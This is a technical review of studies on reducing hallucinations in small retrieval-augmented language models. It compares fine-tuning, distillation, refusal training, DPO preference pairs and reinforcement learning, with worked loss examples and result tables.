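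Qwen3 models showed the same sensitivity, and the smaller ones tended to be more affected. This is one of the few mechanisms for which researchers have compared sizes within a family and found small models worse. But this sensitivity cannot explain Pandey's low scores, because Pandey always put the matching passage first, where Zhang and colleagues found the fewest errors.

Zhang and colleagues ran all 120 orders of five passages and compared the model's internal states just before it began to answer, to see where the answers diverge. States from orders that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers but separated into groups, one for each answer, in the later layers. The answer was therefore largely determined before the model wrote the first word.

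They turned this into a training method, also called Stable-RAG. It decodes one answer from each group and, when some are right and some wrong, uses the most frequent right and wrong answers as a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which a later section explains. With one search method, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 40.8 to 48.1 percent. DPO without the comparison of orders reached 44.8 percent, so comparing orders contributed about half of the gain. Qwen3-8B improved by only 1.5 points. Reordering the passages still affected the trained Llama model, but its rate of hallucinated answers with the answer passage first fell from 50.8 to 28.3 percent.

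### Distraction

Distraction occurs when added text draws a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. Pandey concludes that for models below 7 billion parameters, the presence of added text causes the harm, whatever its quality. In support, Pandey reports that matching passages led models to lose slightly fewer answers they already knew than ordinary search results did, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 7B model.

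That reasoning is weak, because the matching passage saved about the same share of answers at every size (7 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, 8 at 3 billion and 10 at 7 billion). The smaller models had fewer known questions on which to detect a difference; the published percentages imply 86 for the 1.5B model and 166 for the 7B model. The quality of the text probably matters at all three sizes.

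Pandey offers three possible reasons why passages make a model fail on questions it could answer without them. A longer prompt may leave less attention for the question, the instruction to use the context may override the model's memory, or small models may give too much weight to whatever comes first. Pandey directly tested only the instruction. With a prompt that let it fall back on its own knowledge, the 3B model scored 12.5 percent, compared with 12.0 percent with the standard prompt and 19.5 percent without documents. The instruction therefore seems to matter little for that model. But the 3B model seldom refused, while refusals made up nearly a quarter of the 7B model's failures, so permission to use memory might have helped the larger model more. Pandey made only spot checks on the 7B model.

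*Noësis* (Cogotti, 2026), an account of a company's patent-pending retrieval system, includes a more direct observation of distraction. In an earlier version, a single prompt mixed the relevant lines of a broadcast transcript with other search results. For a question about events around second 1,740, the prompt always contained the right lines. A model of about 35 billion parameters answered correctly in every run, but one of about 2 billion usually answered from another part of the same file. Cogotti then put the relevant lines in a labelled section near the top of the prompt and restricted the other search results to the same file. In 24 runs on questions like this, the 2B model gave the right content every time, according to a manual review, although it left out the programme's name in six.

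### Removing the need to extract the answer

For questions about numbers, Noësis also uses ordinary software. When the system takes in a table of audience figures, the software finds the highest and lowest values and when they occurred. It stores these as facts and places them at the top of the prompt. If asked for a programme's peak audience share, the model then only has to report a stated value, 37.5 percent at second 146, instead of searching hundreds of rows.

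Cogotti compared the 2B and 35B models on six questions, with one to three runs of each question under two prompt designs, for 48 answers in all. Both models gave exact values in all 28 runs on numerical questions, and both always declined to give a figure for a programme that did not exist. When one design failed to retrieve a scene needed to answer a question, both models failed to answer.

This is consistent with Pandey's view that small models struggle to extract answers from prose, but does not prove it. Cogotti did not run both models on the same numerical questions with ordinary passages, so it is unknown how large a gap the precomputed facts closed. In a separate test on seven other questions, the 2B model included most of the expected facts (85.7 percent) even when it received only ordinary prose passages, and 97.1 percent with the full system. All these tests are small, use a few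 sources from mostly one field, and come from the system's developer.

The 2B model still had some difficulty reading. In 20 further runs on four broader questions, the 35B model was right every time and the 2B model 19 times. The 2B model's one wrong answer was that the Super Bowl's peak audience share was not available, although the figure was in the prompt.

Precomputing facts works well for values that software can pull from a table, such as prices, dates and laboratory readings. It helps less with questions about what a contract clause allows, because the model still has to read the prose.

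## How far does fine-tuning on good answers reduce the errors?

Training a small model on good answers can make it follow its passages more closely and refuse more of the questions that the passages don't answer. The effect on hallucination is less certain, because most studies of this training measured only whether the answers were correct. In one study of hotel questions, people did check whether the passages supported the answers. Hallucinations fell from 29 to 15 in 100 answers, but answers rated fully correct also fell, from 40 to 18.

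### What the model learns from an example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on prompts paired with good answers. For answering from documents, each prompt contains a question and some passages. The answer is a faithful reply or a refusal, sometimes with written reasoning before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

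Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the example answer, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) computed the loss only on the response, so it didn't measure how well the models predicted the question or the passages.

Suppose the example answer is "Members can borrow six books at a time." After "borrow", one model gives "six" a probability of 60 percent and the wrong number "ten" 35 percent. Another model gives "six" the same probability but gives 35 percent to "up", which could begin the harmless "up to six". Both have the same loss on that token, −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Training will raise the probability of "six" and so lower the combined probability of all other tokens, but the example doesn't show that "ten" is worse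 than "up". Preference training, which compares a good answer with a bad one, can supply that information.

Fine-tuning on good answers has a similar problem with unsupported additions. The training examples don't include wrong answers labeled as wrong, such as one that mentions a café missing from the documents, so they can discourage additions only by ending after the supported facts. If an example answer contains a fact from outside the documents, training makes the model more likely to state it.

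Imitating good answers can also make a model less accurate. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) compares its reinforcement learning method, *CANOE*, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT. The SFT model had a lower exact-match score than untuned Qwen2.5-7B on three of four question sets, including Natural Questions, where it scored 26.5 percent and the untuned model scored 32.2 percent. On a looser accuracy measure, it scored lower on two sets and higher on two. Neither measure shows whether the answers became more or less faithful.

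### Training models to quote

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, to support their statements with literal quotations from the passages (*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*). They call this mid-training because it used about 3.1 million examples and 9.5 billion tokens, but the models still learn by imitation.

To make each example, Langlais and colleagues took a random excerpt from a collection of open documents and had a language model write a question that the excerpt could answer. A keyword search then found related excerpts to use as the other passages, and a 12-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning and the quoted answer. They varied the number of passages from one to ten because models trained on a fixed number could invent passages when they received fewer.

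Quotation makes unsupported additions easier to find, since a reader can look for claims that have no quotation or one that doesn't match. But the model can still misread what it quotes. In one published example, the 350-million-parameter model was asked for the 2011 population of a village on the A5117 road. It quoted the right figure, 4,972, but in the same sentence it also gave the population as 5,117, apparently taken from the road's number. In another, the model wrote that Lennon and McCartney had written "Act Naturally" and attached a quotation that credits two other writers.

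Langlais and colleagues measured accuracy by having a language model compare answers with reference answers. On HotpotQA, both models were about as accurate as the best models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper did not report a hallucination rate. Pleias, the company that developed the models, notes that the benchmarks test only the models' short-answer mode, which leaves less room for additions.

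About 5 percent of the training examples called for a refusal. Langlais and colleagues made these by swapping in a random question unrelated to the passages, so few, if any, examples had passages on the right subject with the answer missing. That may explain a fault they found in testing. When they asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife was and supplied passages about his life that never mentioned her, the model responded with general details of his biography.

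### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. *DRAG* (2025) distils evidence and graphs of related facts from a large model. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) say in *Models for minimalist RAG* that it does this without extensive fine-tuning. OCC-RAG, which relies on fine-tuning, is a clearer test of its effect because Savkin and colleagues measured accuracy, faithfulness and refusal separately.

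Savkin and colleagues trained base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on about 3.25 million synthetic examples. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning in these examples, which identifies the relevant passages, combines their facts and labels the question answerable or unanswerable before giving the answer. They discarded reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

Their refusal examples were harder than those for Pleias-RAG. They removed some of the passages needed to answer each question and had a separate reading model try the question again. If the model no longer found the original answer, the example became a refusal. The remaining passages could therefore still be on the right subject.

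The table compares the trained models with Qwen3's general-purpose versions, which also reasoned in writing before answering. HotpotQA and MuSiQue measure accuracy on answerable questions. ConFiQA measures faithfulness by altering facts in the passages and checking whether the model gives the altered answer. The last column is the share of unanswerable MuSiQue questions that the model refused to answer.

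| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | ConFiQA | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG-1B | 48.5% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.8% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 70.0% |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 57.6% | 36.6% | 79.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 30.7% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| OCC-RAG-1.7B | 60.9% | 38.2% | 81.4% | 87.2% |

The smaller model gained on every measure. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, faithfulness rose by 11 points and refusal by 4, but accuracy on HotpotQA did not change. HotpotQA accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement in faithfulness.

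Savkin and colleagues also report a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + altered answers)

The ratio was 8.3 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.0 percent for OCC-RAG-1.7B. Together with the ConFiQA scores, these ratios imply that remembered answers fell from about 6 to 4 percent of responses, while responses that matched neither the passage nor the original fact fell from about 23 to 14 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the passage better, and the rest from relying less on memory.

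The ConFiQA score counts any response that contains the altered answer, even if the response also adds unsupported details. The results therefore show that training reduced one kind of contradiction, but not whether it reduced unsupported additions.

The refusal results also need some caution because Savkin and colleagues built their multi-step training examples from MuSiQue's training passages, so the test resembled the models' training data. They counted a refusal only if it contained the phrase "Not enough information", so they may have missed refusals that Pleias-RAG worded differently. They did not report how often the models refused answerable questions. OCC-RAG-1.7B answered 38 percent of the answerable MuSiQue questions correctly, but the other 62 percent could be wrong answers or needless refusals. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, however, so more frequent refusals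 alone do not explain its improvement.

### Training to say "I don't know"

In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat for a competition that gave 1 point for a perfect answer, half a point for an acceptable one, nothing for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In the training data, they kept the original answers to comparison questions, questions with false premises, and questions answered by yes, no, true or false, and replaced all other answers with "i don't know".

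This targets over-answering, but it trains the model to refuse or answer based on the type of question. The labels do not depend on whether the documents contain the answer, so an example could include a passage with the answer and still require a refusal. In the library example, "When does the library open?" would be labelled "i don't know" even if the opening hours were in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.096 on 323 questions in the competition's own evaluation. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored zero. Untuned Llama 3 8B, a different model, scored as low as −0.36 with retrieved text on some groups of questions, mostly because it gave many wrong answers. Chen and colleagues did not report a score for Llama-2-7B-chat before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their model did best on questions with false premises,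 scoring 64.6 percent and winning that category in one of the competition's tasks.

To try to recover some of the lost answers, they then built a combined system in which untuned Llama 3 8B answered questions about films from retrieved text and the fine-tuned model handled the rest. On 300 questions, the share of correct answers rose by 2.6 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 1.3, raising the score from 0.073 to 0.086. The competition compared answers with the truth, so "hallucination" in this study means a wrong answer, whether or not a document supports it.

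### Training on one subject

Domain adaptation trains a system on the documents and questions of one field. It should help most with misread terms, like those in the Korean financial chatbot. *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering* (Rakin, Shibly and colleagues, 2024) tested it on hotel conversations, using 14,929 training questions that GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked. Most of the systems tested wrote answers with BART, an older generator with about 400 million parameters.

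People judged each system's answers to 100 questions. For 90 of these, the researchers had inserted false or contradictory information into the passages, and the other ten had no relevant passage. The first system in the table was not trained on hotel data. For the second, the researchers trained the generator and the part of the search that encodes questions. For the third, they also updated the encoding of the passages.

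| System | Hallucinated | Supported | Supported and fully correct | Supported but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 | 71 | 40 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned | 23 | 77 | 26 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned with passage encoder | 15 | 85 | 18 | 24 |

The best system hallucinated about half as often as the original, but it gave fewer than half as many fully correct answers. Many of its other answers were ambiguous or incomplete. A vague answer makes fewer claims that an annotator could mark as unsupported, so vagueness may explain some of the drop in hallucination.

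In a separate accuracy test, by contrast, exact match rose from 4.0 to 17.4 percent, although those questions did not use the altered passages. Better search may also have contributed to both gains, since the share of searches that found the answer in the top five passages rose from 11.2 to 24.4 percent. The figures therefore do not isolate what the generator learned. With only 100 questions, the fall from 29 to 23 could also be chance.

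Domain training did not teach the systems to refuse unanswerable questions. Rakin and colleagues report hallucinated answers to all ten questions that had no relevant passage. If that includes the best system, ten of its 15 hallucinations came from those questions and only five from the other 90. Adding refusal examples would then be a more promising next step than adding hotel data. Rakin and colleagues did not count misread terms separately, so it is unclear whether training reduced them.

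### B1ade and reinforcement learning

Subramanian and colleagues trained an early version of B1ade-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Amazon, with SFT. They then switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, so the final version is not a test of SFT. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, four in this case, and a program scores each one. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Unlike SFT, GRPO therefore penalises some of the model's own answers. The score was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, so a fluent answer with one wrong number could still score well.

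The training data contained 2.2 million examples, mostly general instructions and reasoning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers in a RAG test from 0 to 1.

| Model | Training | Correctness | Faithfulness | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1ade, first version | SFT | 0.521 | 0.644 | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No B1ade training | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.684 |
| B1ade, final version | GRPO | 0.541 | 0.681 | 0.654 |

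Subramanian and colleagues present the rise from 0.590 to 0.654 as an improvement over SFT, but the two versions used different base models. The first started from GPT-NeoX and the final one from Llama-3.2-1B, which scored higher than both versions before any B1ade training. The useful comparison is between the last two rows, where faithfulness rose by 0.042 and correctness fell by 0.095. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, GRPO instead raised Llama-3.2-1B's correctness by 0.047 and lowered its faithfulness by 0.009.

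The final model also used phrases such as "based on the passage" in 42.4 percent of its answers, up from 35.4 percent for the untuned Llama-3.2-1B. The judge rated 68 percent of these attributions good, down from 72 percent for the untuned model. One answer began "Based on the passage" and then named the wrong influenza protein, although the passage identified the right one. More frequent attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model makes fewer errors.

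### Scores inflated by repetition

Subramanian and colleagues found that some small models could score well without choosing an answer. PubMedQA asks biomedical questions that can be answered yes, no or maybe. Llama-3.2-1B repeated all three options in 321 of 500 cases. Its accuracy was 80 percent when the scoring program accepted any response containing the right word, but 16.8 percent under stricter scoring.

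Pythia 1.4B repeated part of its instructions, including the word "yes", in 276 of the 500 cases. Removing those repetitions lowered its score from 44 to 9 percent. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, OPT 1.3B copied the entire context for every question under the original prompt.

These failures can distort any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. If training teaches a model to give one short answer, a loose accuracy score could fall even though the model has improved. Copied passages can also get a good score from a faithfulness detector, since the documents support everything in them. Subramanian and colleagues dealt with the problem by reading only the text after an answer marker and counting contradictory answers as wrong. A test of faithfulness should also check whether the response answers the question.

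## How is an error profile turned into preference pairs?

A developer who knows which mistakes a model makes can pair each faulty answer with a corrected version and train the model to prefer the correction. In one 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of responses in which people found a hallucination from 34 to 26 percent. It is less clear whether the pairs should match the proportions of contradictions and unsupported additions in the model's own errors.

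### The DPO loss

Unlike SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, use the standard loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in preferred answer − change in rejected answer))

The change in an answer compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training began:

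change = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β tends to keep the model closer to the reference, because a smaller change is enough to bring the loss near zero.

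Suppose a passage says that Harrow Lane Library closed for repairs on 3 March and reopened on 14 April. The preferred answer is "The library reopened on 14 April" and the rejected one is "The library reopened on 14 March." Before training, the model gives "April" a probability of 60 percent after "The library reopened on 14" and "March" 30 percent. The model is still identical to the reference model, so neither answer's probability has changed relative to the reference, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

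After some training, the probability of "April" has risen from 60 to 80 percent and that of "March" has fallen from 30 to 10 percent. The log-probability of the preferred answer, "April", has changed by log(0.80 / 0.60), or 0.29, and that of the rejected answer, "March", by log(0.10 / 0.30), or −1.10. The difference is 1.39. With β at 0.5, σ(0.5 × 1.39) is about 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41.

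The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If "April" had fallen to 40 percent and "March" to 5 percent, the loss would also be 0.41, even though the model would give 55 percent to other words. DPO can therefore make the right answer less likely, as long as the probability of the wrong one falls further. Adding the SFT loss on the preferred answer works against this. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that ask clarifying questions, gave the two losses equal weight.

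### Why the two answers should differ only in the error

In the library pair, the words before the month are the same in both answers. Each model assigns them the same probability in both, so those probabilities cancel out of the loss, which then trains only the choice of month.

Suppose the rejected answer were instead "Good news! It reopened on 14 March." The model being trained could lower the loss by avoiding "Good news!" and learn little about dates. A corrected answer can cause the same problem if the model that writes it also changes the tone, the order of the facts or the length.

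An unsupported addition is harder to isolate. If the preferred answer is a correct sentence and the rejected answer is the same sentence followed by "It also has a café", the shared sentence cancels and the pair only contrasts stopping with continuing. The model may learn to omit unsupported facts, or it may just learn to write less.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *RAG-HAT* that models trained on their corrected answers wrote less. To counter this, the researchers deleted one random sentence from some of the preferred answers and used the shortened versions as additional rejected answers. These made up 4,551 of the 19,721 pairs. Training on both kinds of pair encourages a model to drop unsupported content while keeping the rest.

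### Correcting answers that models have written

Song, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the news company NewsBreak, started with real answers and corrected the errors. They first trained a detector, based on Llama 3 8B, on RAGTruth's human labels. These labels do not explain the errors, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write explanations for the training data and retry whenever its verdict disagreed with the human label.

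The finished detector labels an answer and describes what is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo then uses the description to rewrite the answer with as few changes as possible. The detector checks the new version, and if it finds another hallucination, the process repeats. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

GPT-4 Turbo also revises borderline claims in answers that the detector passes. In one case, a model had called an ale "popular among customers" based on a single review. These revisions bring subtle additions into the training data, but they also mean that a pair's rejected answer may not contain a clear hallucination.

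Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, the model being trained, wrote only some of the rejected answers. About 61 percent of the pairs came from answers that GPT and Llama models had written for RAGTruth. The rest came from Qwen's answers to RAGTruth prompts, questions from MS MARCO and news articles. The training data therefore reflected several models' mistakes, weighted toward those the detector could find.

The detector missed 27 percent of the hallucinated answers to RAGTruth's test questions and 40 percent of the hallucinated summaries. An error it misses can remain in the preferred answer. Both answers then contain the error, so training on the pair does not discourage it.

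Song, Wang and colleagues compared the model before and after training on 450 RAGTruth prompts, covering questions, business descriptions and summaries.

| Judge | Hallucinated before | Hallucinated after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.4% | 25.7% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3% | 41.3% | 20% |
| Their own detector | 36.9% | 22.7% | 38% |

The human evaluation is the most trustworthy result. It amounts to about 39 fewer faulty responses out of 450, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The detector shows the largest improvement, probably because it also selected the training data. A model trained to avoid what a detector flags may improve more on that detector's test than in human evaluation.

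The researchers did not break down the reduction by error type or task, so it could have come mainly from one type of error or one task. A developer whose main problem is wrong figures cannot tell from this result whether the method would help.

Training did not appear to reduce answer quality. People preferred the trained model's answer in 40.8 percent of comparisons and the original model's in 33.2 percent. A simpler method produced a similar hallucination rate. When the original model regenerated flagged answers once, GPT-4 Turbo found hallucinations in 44.2 percent of the final answers, compared with 41.3 percent for the trained model, a difference that could be due to chance. However, regeneration can double the waiting time and requires running the detector on every answer.

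### Inserting chosen errors into correct text

A developer can also create a preference pair by introducing errors into a correct answer. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from JPMorgan Chase, did this with reference summaries of news articles, using the original summaries as the preferred answers.

To create contradictions, software finds names, dates and other specific items in the summary, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values. To create additions, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites one or more sentences to include extra details, which the article may or may not support. The developer controls the type and amount of error and doesn't need a detector to find it.

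The inserted errors may not resemble the model's own. Suppose the reference model gives "April" 60 percent and the inserted month, "October", only 0.01 percent. Reducing "October" to 0.0025 percent lowers the loss to 0.41, the same as in the earlier example, even if "April" stays at 60 percent and "March" at 30. The model is then as likely as before to give the wrong month. Errors taken from the model's own answers avoid this problem, because the model has already made them.

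Kebir and colleagues use a third method that falls between the first two. They train one model with the retrieved passages and another without them, then generate each rejected text by choosing at random which model supplies each token. The text is fluent but contains both contradictions and unsupported details. The developer can set how often the model trained without passages supplies a token, but not how many errors of each type result.

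#### The mix of errors

Lakara and colleagues tested several mixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o divided each summary into statements and checked them against the article. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that GPT-4o judged to be supported by the article.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None inserted | 0.73 |
| Contradictions only | 0.71 |
| Contradictions and heavy additions | 0.71 |
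| Contradictions and light additions | 0.77 |
| Contradictions with both light and heavy additions | 0.74 |

Light additions affect one sentence, while heavy ones affect at least half of the sentences. A pair with no inserted error would be two identical summaries, so the first row is presumably the SFT model, which had the same score.

The best mix fits the argument for small differences. Heavy rewriting changes the wording of most of the summary, so the model can learn to prefer one style over another. The low score for contradictions alone would also make sense if most of the model's errors were additions. But Lakara and colleagues did not test additions alone, so the table does not show whether contradictions contributed to the best result.

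The differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. Scores across the whole table span only 0.06, and the paper's appendix lists a standard deviation of 0.04 for the score of 0.77. It is unclear whether that deviation covers repeated training, repeated judging or something else. These results are a reason to try light additions first, but not good evidence that this mix is best.

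Training on more rejected answers did not help. Lakara and colleagues tried three ways of using three rejected summaries for each preferred one, and all three scored 0.73 or 0.74 at 0.5 billion parameters. The choice of β also made little difference. In a smaller experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, faithfulness stayed between 0.634 and 0.651 for β values from 0.2 to 0.8.

#### The effect of model size

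The same experiment covered four sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Untrained | SFT | DPO | DPO gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

DPO's advantage over SFT at 0.5 billion parameters is uncertain. The appendix gives the SFT score as 0.75 instead of 0.73, which halves the gain to 0.02. Either figure is within one standard deviation of the DPO score. Choosing a larger model made a much bigger difference. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model was more faithful than the smallest model after DPO.

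Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most, but their scoring method may have hidden some of the benefit for larger ones. RAGTruth summaries that people had found free of hallucination scored only 0.97 on average with this method. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 0.96 after SFT, so DPO had almost no room to raise its score.

The task was summarisation, where models make a different mix of errors, so none of these gains necessarily carries over to question answering.

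### Pairs for conflicts between memory and passage

Bi and colleagues built preference pairs for one cause of contradictions, a model's tendency to answer from memory instead of from the passages. They took facts from the database Wikidata, wrote passages about them and changed the facts. In one example, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as a United States citizen and Željko Komšić as the country's president. The model is asked to name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, which matches the passages, and the rejected answer is Charles III.

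The table gives the share of answers that followed the altered passage on questions about a single fact. SFT used only the preferred answers.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

DPO raised the share by 31 to 50 percentage points, while SFT raised it by less than two. The training and test questions were constructed the same way, which favours the trained models, but DPO also made large gains on altered passages for Natural Questions.

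The SFT result looks unusually weak. When Savkin and colleagues trained their OCC-RAG models on written reasoning, without preference pairs, faithfulness on the same benchmark, ConFiQA, rose by 11 and 15 points. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B's exact match on ConFiQA rose from 49.2 percent to 65.1 percent with SFT and 66.3 percent with Context-DPO. The advantage of preference pairs over well-designed SFT may therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

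Preference pairs had a clearer advantage over SFT in Si and colleagues' tests on four ordinary question sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Average accuracy was 44.8 percent before training, 21.0 percent after SFT and 43.8 percent after Context-DPO. Context-DPO lowered accuracy more on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test of whether a model follows the text, from 52.0 to 37.5 percent. It raised faithfulness scores for longer writing by about one point or less.

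Those results suggest that conflict pairs teach a fairly narrow skill. They directly address cases where the passage contradicts the model's prior knowledge. Inventing a café involves no such conflict, and misreading a table may not either. Yu and colleagues attributed few of the errors they added to RAGTruth to prior knowledge, so conflict pairs alone would probably leave most hallucinations in place.

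### Rewarding faithful answers

Reinforcement learning can work without rejected answers. Si and colleagues' CANOE uses a version of GRPO, the training method used for B1ade, and scores each of the model's answers with fixed rules instead of a judge.

GPT-4o wrote 10,000 training questions with passages, based on Wikidata facts. Some passages state the answer directly, and others require several steps, mix in unrelated text or contain deliberately false facts. The model has to write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn three points:

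- One point if the short answer exactly matches the expected answer.
- One point if the model can produce the expected short answer from its own long answer, without the passage.
- One point for the required format.

The second rule tests the long answer indirectly. If the model is asked where Super Mario comes from, it might write "Super Mario originated from Japan." The training software then replaces the passage with that sentence and asks the question again. If the model responds "Japan", the long answer gets the point. Si and colleagues added this rule because models trained only on short answers began to copy fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write longer responses.

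The rule does little to discourage unsupported additions. The sentence "Super Mario originated from Japan and was named after the designer's uncle" would earn the same point whether or not the passage mentions an uncle. A wrong date elsewhere in the long answer would usually carry no penalty either. The reward mainly trains the model to find the requested fact and keep it in the answer.

Si and colleagues report that CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average score over 11 tasks by 22.6 percent. The average combines accuracy on short questions with faithfulness scores for longer texts, so it does not isolate the effect on additions. If most errors are additions, a reward would also have to check the other claims in the answer, which again requires a reliable detector.

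### When the retrieved text is wrong

Both Context-DPO and CANOE train models to repeat false statements from a passage. This keeps answers faithful to the passage, but it can stop a model from using its own knowledge to correct errors. When Bi and colleagues altered the passages for Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original, true answer 40.9 percent of the time before Context-DPO training and 1.4 percent of the time after it. If the alterations had been mistakes in a real document, the trained model would have passed nearly all of them on to the user.

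The models kept their knowledge after the training. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplies no passages, changed by about two percentage points at most. They could still choose true answers without a passage but had learned to give a passage priority when they had one.

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tried to teach models to reject false text without ignoring useful text. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after reading a misleading hint. They used the correct response as the preferred one and the misled response as the rejected one. They then used the same pair with four prompts: one without a hint, one with the misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text.

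Their test has 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge, each with the same four versions. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy.

| Method | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
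| DPO, all four versions equally | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

Training only on misleading hints made the model resist correct ones as well. Its accuracy was 14 points lower with a correct hint than with no hint. Training equally on all four versions avoided this and gave almost the same protection against misleading hints. Qwen3-4B lost less than 3 points on correct hints when trained only on misleading ones.

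A warning in the prompt gave most of the benefit of balanced DPO without any training. With misleading hints, the warning raised Llama's accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 8.7 for balanced DPO, and Qwen3-4B's by 17.7, compared with 18.2. DPO's main advantage was that accuracy did not fall on the other three versions. These results come from a single training seed, so differences of a point or two are not reliable.

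The hints that looked like retrieved documents were especially persuasive. They overturned 52 percent of the answers that the untrained Qwen3-4B had got right on its own, and 25 percent after balanced training. The test differs from ordinary RAG, though, because the models could often work out the answer without any added text. By contrast, a model cannot detect a wrong closing time in a library's notice unless it already has the right one.

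The two kinds of pair can also reward opposite behaviour. If a passage gives the closing time as 5 p.m. but the model correctly remembers 6 p.m., Bi and colleagues would mark "5 p.m." as the preferred answer, while Sun, Chow and colleagues would mark "6 p.m." Mixing both kinds without an instruction about whether the passage or the model's memory takes priority would teach the model inconsistent rules. For private or frequently updated documents, following the passage is usually the better rule, because the model has little basis for overruling it.

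### Should the pairs match the error profile?

None of these studies compares preference pairs matched to a model's measured error profile with a generic mix. Lakara and colleagues varied the mix of error types but did not first measure how often the model made each type. Song, Wang and colleagues drew their pairs from real errors, so their data roughly followed an error profile, but most of the errors came from other models, and they did not test a different mix.

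The experiment by Sun, Chow and colleagues supports mixing different kinds of context more than it supports any exact proportion. Leaving out any one of the three versions that had no misleading hint lowered Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The researchers fixed the equal shares in advance and did not compare them with other balanced proportions. The four groups were also kinds of context, not kinds of hallucination.

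Matching the pairs to the error profile puts the most training examples where the model makes the most mistakes, but the number of pairs for each error type depends on how the developer measures the profile. Based on the earlier figures for RAGTruth's answers, a set of 10,000 pairs would include 750 contradictions if the developer measures the amount of hallucinated text, about 2,000 if they count individual errors and additions are three times as long as contradictions, and 130 if they rely on Yamada and Arase's detector.

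The DPO loss is another reason not to copy the proportions exactly, because its push on a pair weakens as the model learns to separate the two answers. In the library example, the push after training is two-thirds as strong as at the start. Thousands of pairs with similar additions may therefore teach the model less and less, while a few hundred more pairs with contradictions could still be useful. Frequency also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does.

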